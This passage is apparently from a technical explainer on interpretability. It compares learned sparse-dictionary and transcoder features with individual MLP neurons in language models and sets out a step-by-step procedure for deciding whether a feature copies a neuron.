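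Adding neurons' activations can filter out their unrelated meanings. Suppose one neuron activates at 1 on "red" and "transparent", another activates at 1 on every color, and a feature fires only when their sum exceeds 1.5. The feature fires on "red", where the sum is 2, but not on "transparent" or "blue", where the sum is 1.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found two features in one of their transcoders that seem to work roughly like this. Both had only the token "red" among their top examples, and each decoder vector was approximately a mixture of neuron 5039, neuron 7405 and two weaker neurons. Other features in the same transcoder captured neuron 5039's uses for transparency and visibility, so the transcoder had separated meanings that the neuron mixes.

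In Google's transcoder for the same layer, by contrast, the features that mattered for the prediction were related to the three individual neurons, and one of those features still mixed "red" with "transparent". So whether a researcher finds a combination of neurons or a copy of one can depend on the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the evidence, which comes from one prompt, as preliminary. The two "red" features are also active at the same time, so they may not be separate units.

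### Explaining behavior with neurons alone

Arora and colleagues tested whether learned features are needed to find a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for a particular behavior. In one task, the model had to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They measured the model's preference m as the logit of the correct verb, "have", minus that of the incorrect one, "has".

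They scored each unit by multiplying two numbers:

score = Δv × ∂m/∂v

Δv is the change in the unit's activation when the subject switches between singular and plural. The second number is the slope of m with respect to that activation, calculated in a simplified version of the model that holds the normalization, the attention patterns and part of each neuron's nonlinearity fixed. A gated neuron still multiplies two terms, so multiplying each term by its slope and adding the results would count the product twice. For 3 × 4 = 12, each term contributes 12, for a total of 24. The method, called RelP, therefore halves the slopes at each such product.

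The researchers kept the units with the highest scores, held all the others at their average activations and calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_none is the preference when every unit is at its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. They also did the reverse, holding only the circuit at its average, which should remove the preference if the circuit is complete. They chose the units using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs.

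In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier came close to the ideal result on both tests. With an older scoring method, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features, but RelP closed this gap. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. So neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because of the scoring method.

A second task used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the method found 257 important neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another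 state. For most of the 50 questions, changing a single neuron from the capital-naming group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

These results are strong evidence against assuming that neurons are the wrong unit for tracing a model's behavior, and they suggest that a new dictionary should have to outperform the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared attribution graphs built from neurons and from transcoder features, and found that many features had a neuron with similar top examples, effects on the output and connections to other units. This is a likely reason why the two approaches can perform similarly.

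But neurons in a small circuit can still have more than one meaning each. The verb task uses sentences from four fixed templates, so a neuron's unrelated meanings may never come up. One neuron in the circuit activates negatively on plural subjects in English and, less clearly, positively on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese verb forms. In the Dallas example, the researchers interpreted only 23 of the 257 neurons in detail, and they acknowledge that full circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to understand easily.

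### Why learned features may still be easier to interpret

The main reply is that learned features have clearer meanings across their whole activation range. Besides collecting human ratings, Bricken and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each unit and use it to predict the unit's activations on new text. Half of the test excerpts came from across the activation range. The predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. The model also used the explanations to predict which tokens a unit promotes, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%. Transcoder features likewise did better in the sort test in Gemma 3 4B once it included weaker activations.

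This reply is compatible with the results on circuits. Arora and colleagues showed that a few neurons can account for the model's behavior on a known task, where the prompt narrows down what each neuron could mean. Without that context, when a researcher sees only that a unit is active on an unknown text, a learned feature is usually more informative than a neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons on each token and passed their combined output through a trained linear map. This changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, although the transcoders reconstructed the layer's output better. The result suggests that a neuron's weak activations, where its meaning is least clear, often matter little for predictions. However, the comparison favors the neurons, because the researchers trained the map partly to preserve the model's predictions, while transcoders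 are ordinarily trained only to reproduce the layer's output. Without the map, the neurons did poorly in Gemma 3 4B.

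## When the tests disagree, and how to combine them

These tests may give conflicting answers about the same feature. The neuron most correlated with a feature may hardly appear in the feature's weights, or a feature may write in the same direction as a neuron but fire on different tokens. A quick extra measurement can often show why the tests disagree.

### Why correlation and weights can name different neurons

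In an SAE trained on MLP activations, correlation occasionally reveals a similar neuron that the decoder entries don't reveal. Bricken and colleagues suggested that this might happen because neurons' activations differ in scale. They didn't test this, but a short calculation supports it.

If the SAE's reconstruction is accurate, each neuron's activation is approximately a constant plus the sum of every feature's activation times its decoder entry for that neuron. Suppose the activation of our feature is uncorrelated with that of every other feature. Its correlation with neuron i is then

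r = dᵢ σ_f / σᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's decoder entry for the neuron, σ_f is the standard deviation of the feature's activation and σᵢ is that of the neuron's. Since σ_f is the same for all neurons, correlation ranks them by decoder entry divided by the neuron's own spread.

For example, let σ_f be 1. Neuron A has a decoder entry of 0.5 and a spread of 5, so its correlation with the feature is 0.1. Neuron B has a decoder entry of 0.2 and a spread of 0.5, so its correlation is 0.4. Neuron A ranks first by decoder entry, but neuron B ranks first by correlation.

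Squaring the numbers shows that they measure different things. The squared decoder entry is the share of the feature's vector that lies on the neuron (25% for A and 4% for B). The squared correlation is the share of the neuron's variation that comes from the feature (1% for A and 16% for B).

In an extreme case, a neuron with an entry of 0.2 could also have a spread of 0.2, giving a correlation of 1. The feature is not a copy of this neuron, because 96% of its decoder vector lies on other neurons. But the neuron varies only when the feature does, so anyone who read the neuron's examples would have found the same concept. The decoder test would miss this neuron. The SAE's training makes such cases more likely because it measures error in absolute terms, so a 10% error on a neuron with a spread of 5 can add more to the loss than ignoring a neuron with a spread of 0.2.

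A researcher can check whether scale explains a conflict by dividing each decoder entry by the neuron's standard deviation and ranking the neurons again. If the new ranking still disagrees with correlation, the likely cause is that the feature often fires together with other features. A feature for HTML tags might have no weight on a neuron but still correlate with it because a feature for code activates that neuron on the same tokens. Either scale or features firing together could explain why the two methods chose different neurons, 67 and 227, for the DNA feature.

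### When the weights match but the firing does not

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a matching decoder vector predicts matching activity. They took 301 feature-neuron pairs, 43 from each of seven layers, using Google's sparse transcoder for Gemma 3 4B. In every pair, the feature's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the neuron's write direction. The encoder cosines ranged from 0.30 to 1.00.

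The analysis covered the 238 pairs whose feature fired more than 50 times when the model ran on 20,320 tokens. The median AUC was 0.977, but 29% of pairs scored below 0.7. Few scores fell between 0.85 and 0.95.

The encoder cosine largely separated the good pairs from the bad ones. The table uses a rescaled AUC, 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Encoder cosine | Pairs | Median rescaled AUC | Equivalent AUC |
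|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 29 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 15 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 35 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.85 to 1.00 | 119 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

Comparing only the decoder vectors would have classified all of these features as copies of single neurons. But when the encoder cosine is below 0.7, the neuron typically predicts the feature's firing only a little better than chance.

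The medians may make the separation look cleaner than it is. The table leaves out 40 of the 238 pairs without explanation. About 69 pairs had an AUC below 0.7, but only 44 pairs in the table have an encoder cosine below 0.7. At least 25 of the low-AUC pairs must therefore have an encoder cosine of 0.7 or higher or be among the missing 40. The 29% figure also isn't an estimate of how common such mismatches are in the whole dictionary, because the researchers deliberately included a wide range of encoder cosines.

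The median AUC also varied by layer, from at least 0.98 in layers 20, 25, 30 and 33 to 0.87 in layer 15 and 0.56 in layer 10. Because these figures are the higher of the AUC and 1 minus the AUC, even an unrelated neuron would typically score about 0.53 with 50 firings. So half of the pairs in layer 10 were close to chance, even though their decoder vectors matched.

The addition features in Llama 3.1 8B show a similar pattern. On ordinary text, the 63 features whose decoder vectors closely matched an addition neuron had a median AUC of 0.92. The 24 looser matches, which also had low encoder similarity, had a median of 0.69.

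These results seem to conflict with those from the student network trained on children's stories, where one feature's activations correlated at 0.989 with a neuron's even though encoder matches were poor throughout. This may be partly because the 0.989 comes from a single pair, which may not be typical. The student also had only four features per neuron and roughly one whose decoder vector matched each neuron, so that feature had to reproduce most of the neuron's activity. Google's transcoder has about 26 features per neuron, so several can write in nearly the same direction while firing on different tokens.

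The inputs may matter as well, since a mismatch between encoder vectors has little effect in directions along which the input hardly varies. The following formula takes this into account:

weighted cosine = eᵀΣw / √(eᵀΣe × wᵀΣw)

Here e is the feature's encoder vector, w is the neuron's input direction, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The result is the correlation on real text between two weighted sums of the inputs, one using e as the weights and the other using w.

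A feature with an ordinary cosine of 0.15 and a weighted cosine of 0.95 would respond to almost the same inputs as the neuron on normal text. If both cosines are low, the feature responds to something else. Calculating the weighted cosine for the story model and for Gemma would show how much of the difference between the two models comes from their inputs.

A good encoder match can also mislead if the encoder was initialized to match neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder vectors of some transcoders for a mixture-of-experts model to the neurons' input directions. After training, some features still had high encoder similarity to a neuron, but their decoder vectors had never come close to that neuron's write direction.

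### When the firing matches but the weights do not

The opposite conflict appeared in the smaller MLP layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. The original layer has a neuron for opening brackets around asides. No neuron in the smaller layer matched its weights, but the activation of one that fired on opening brackets before citations had a correlation of 0.39 with the original's. That is higher than the correlation most features in Claude 3 Sonnet had with any neuron. Even so, the two neurons have different effects. The cosine between their write directions was only 0.08, and the new neuron pushed the output the wrong way along the original's write direction.

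Some overlap in firing is normal even for features that don't match a neuron. For each transcoder feature in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the neuron whose input direction was closest to the feature's encoder vector. When the feature was active, this neuron was among the layer's 128 most active neurons 63% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. At least one of the next three closest neurons was among them 75% of the time. These figures cover every feature that fired at least ten times in a sample of 10 million tokens, and most features in this dictionary aren't neuron features. So if a neuron is usually active when a feature fires, that is weak evidence that the feature is a copy of the neuron.

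### Which results support which answer

The table shows how to read combinations of results for the best-matching neuron. For a transcoder, the decoder share is the squared cosine between the feature's decoder vector and the neuron's write direction.

| Correlation | AUC | Decoder share | Encoder match | Examples across the activation range | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Most of the vector | Close | Same meanings at every level | Copy |
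| Low to moderate | Near 1 | Most of the vector | Close | Same meanings, but only where the neuron is strongly active | Thresholded copy |
| Moderate for several neurons | Often high | Under half for one neuron, most of the vector for a few together | Close to a mixture of the same neurons | A meaning that the neurons have in common | Small mix |
| Low for every neuron | Varies | Small, even for the ten best neurons together | Poor | No neuron resembles the feature | Wide spread |
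| Low | Near 0.5 | Most of the vector | Poor | Different texts | Undecided: same effect, different trigger |
| High | Near 1 | Small | Poor | Similar texts | Undecided: similar trigger, different weights |

When a feature is a thresholded copy of a neuron, the AUC and the weights matter more than the correlation. Scale or the weighted cosine may explain the last pattern. When a feature shares only a neuron's effect, the feature may be a product of incomplete training. Retraining the dictionary shows whether the feature comes back.

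A wide spread rules out a copy, but a random direction would produce the same pattern.

The table gives few exact cut-offs because those in use are conventions. Researchers have used 0.3 for a notable correlation, 35% for a dominant decoder share, and anything from 0.5 to 0.9 for a weight match. In layer 21 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found two features that follow the same neuron's activity across character positions, each with a slight offset. The average of the encoder and decoder cosines is 0.70 for one feature and 0.68 for the other. A cut-off of 0.69 would count only the first as a match, even though the two behave much alike. It therefore helps to check whether the answer changes at a slightly higher or lower threshold, and to report the numbers themselves.

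### A procedure for one feature

The available weight comparisons depend on which activations the researchers trained the dictionary on.

| Training site | Comparison on the output side | Comparison on the input side |
|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | Decoder entries, both as they are and divided by each neuron's spread | Encoder entries |
| MLP output | Decoder vector with the neurons' write directions | None with the neurons' input weights; rely on activations |
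| Transcoder | Decoder vector with the neurons' write directions | Encoder vector with the neurons' input directions |
| Residual stream | Decoder vector with the write directions of neurons in all earlier layers | None with the neurons' input weights; rely on activations |

The vectors must be in the same coordinates before a researcher compares them. Shabalin and Piotrowski, for example, examined two cross-layer transcoders that read the residual stream before the model normalizes and rescales it for the MLP layer. They therefore had to apply the same rescaling to the neurons' input directions.

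1. **Split the neurons by sign.** In a gated layer, treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. ReLU neurons don't need this step. A ReLU neuron can still go quiet when a feature fires, so rank correlations by size and ignore their sign.

2. **Make a shortlist from both activations and weights.** Take the five or ten best neurons by correlation, by AUC and by each available weight comparison, and combine the lists. Using several neurons reduces the risk that a polysemantic neuron hides the one the feature copies. A feature that fires on 0.03% of tokens needs a sample of about 170,000 tokens to fire 50 times, and far more for a stable correlation. It can also help to leave out the start of each document. In one of their samples, Shabalin and Piotrowski dropped the first eight positions because these produced extreme activations, which can distort a correlation.

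3. **Inspect the full activation range.** For the feature and each shortlisted neuron, read examples from equal intervals between zero and the maximum activation. Look separately at tokens where both are active, where only the neuron is strongly active and where only the feature is active. To tell a thresholded copy from a feature that picks out only one of the neuron's meanings, count how many of the feature's active tokens are also among the neuron's most active ones. If no single neuron fits, try to rebuild the decoder vector from two, four and ten neurons.

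4. **Compare every score with a random baseline.** Run the same search for random directions and for random mixtures of neurons. This matters most when many neurons go into a prediction, because a large set can predict almost anything to some extent. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the neurons of a smaller imitation layer to predict those of the original. They explained 86% of the variance for original neurons with a close match in the smaller layer. But they also explained 53% for neurons that the smaller layer didn't seem to represent at all.

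5. **Ablate the feature and the neuron separately.** Compare how each change affects the predictions, token by token. For a thresholded copy with the activation ReLU(n − 1), where n is the neuron's activation, the effects differ even when both units fire. At n = 5, setting the neuron to zero removes 5, while ablating the feature removes only 4. Ablate a third unit with similar activity as a control, and ablate related features together as well as one at a time, since the model may tolerate losing any one of them.

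A researcher who only wants to know whether the feature is a copy of a neuron can often stop after the third step. If a neuron accounts for 90% of the decoder vector, closely matches the encoder and activates on the same examples as the feature, ablation is unlikely to change the answer. Ablation is necessary to claim that the model uses a feature, especially one spread over many neurons.

### The procedure applied to the Arabic script feature

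Bricken and colleagues ran much of this procedure on the Arabic script feature in 2023, before most of the later tests existed.

| Step | Reported in 2023? | Result, or what the step would add |
|---|---|---|
| Split neurons by sign | Not needed | The layer uses ReLU neurons |
| Shortlist by correlation | Yes | Neuron 489, for mixed non-English languages |
| Shortlist by decoder entries | Yes | 27 entries of at least 0.1 in size, with the three largest all negative |
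| Divide the entries by each neuron's spread | No | Would find a specific neuron with small activations |
| Calculate the AUC and count shared top tokens | No | Would test directly for a thresholded copy |
| Compare the encoder entries | No | Would show which neurons make the feature fire |
| Inspect the full range | Yes | Arabic makes up 25% to 98% of the feature's tokens, depending on activation, but only a sliver of neuron 489's |
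| Compare the weights with random directions | No | A random direction would have about 12 entries of that size |
| Ablate the feature | Yes | The model predicts Arabic characters less well |
| Ablate neuron 489 | No | Would show whether its effects differ from the feature's |

These results rule out both an exact and a thresholded copy, even without the AUC, because the feature's largest positive decoder entry can't exceed 0.44.

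The published figures aren't enough to tell whether the feature is a mix of a few neurons or spread across many. The 27 larger entries account for at least 27% of the decoder vector's squared length, but they could account for nearly all of it. If 24 of them are barely above 0.1 in size, the other three, which are negative, could account for as much as 76%. The feature would then mostly record that three neurons are less active than usual.

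The figures are also consistent with a single entry of −0.86. A feature could have such an entry if one neuron were active on nearly all text except Arabic. That seems unlikely, but none of the top examples would reveal it, because the neuron would be inactive on Arabic text. Measuring the average activation of those three neurons on Arabic and on other text would settle the question.
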